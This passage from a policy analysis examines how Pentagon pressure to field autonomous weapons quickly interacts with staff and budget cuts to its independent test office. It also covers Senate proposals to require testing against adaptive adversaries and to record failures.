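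A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing. In the letter, which DefenseScoop quotes, Gallego warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in other countries because of accidents with autonomous weapons, and that such accidents might be "deliberately triggered by foreign adversarial manipulation of hastily fielded systems". An enemy trying to cause one would want the weapon to work well enough to hit a target the enemy had chosen.

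The pressure for speed has grown since then. On September 30 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that its mission includes a promise to "operationalize adaptation". The article gives milestones for a commander, careers in robotics and authority to buy equipment, but none for testing.

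There is a decent argument for fielding weapons quickly. A weapon that spends three years in testing will meet an enemy who has had three years to change, and Ukraine's drone units have learned things at the front that they would not have learned on a test range. But an army learns from fast fielding only if somebody records what went wrong and tests the fix. American forces also do most of their learning in peacetime, when no enemy is around to show them what they missed.

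The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has the main responsibility for independent checks. Under the 2023 directive, it oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major weapons, and evaluates whether the services have allowed for what an adversary might do. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025. It also proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

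The services must still test their autonomous weapons whether or not the office oversees them, but the cuts leave fewer people to notice if a service tests against an enemy that is too easy to beat. Cheap drones were likely to get less of the office's attention even before the cuts, because it automatically approves test plans only for major programs and must select any others individually.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took the opposite approach in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defense bill would write the review process into law and make the same test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". A law would be much harder to undo than a directive, which a later defense secretary could rewrite. The draft would also set up a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could help show when an enemy's new trick had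 started to work. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons, and its draft was only one step toward a law. If Congress passed the duty and accepted the budget cut, the office would have to do more work with a third of the money.

An earlier provision, Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, is already law. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and add it to its purchasing rules, according to *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The framework could eventually bind contractors directly, but it deals with cybersecurity, so it is more likely to make a model's weights harder to steal than to help a drone recognize a dummy tank. The first status report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026.

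Public evidence doesn't establish whether the military now tests less against adapting enemies than it did before the cuts. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, and a budget figure doesn't show how many red teams went into the field or what they were allowed to try.
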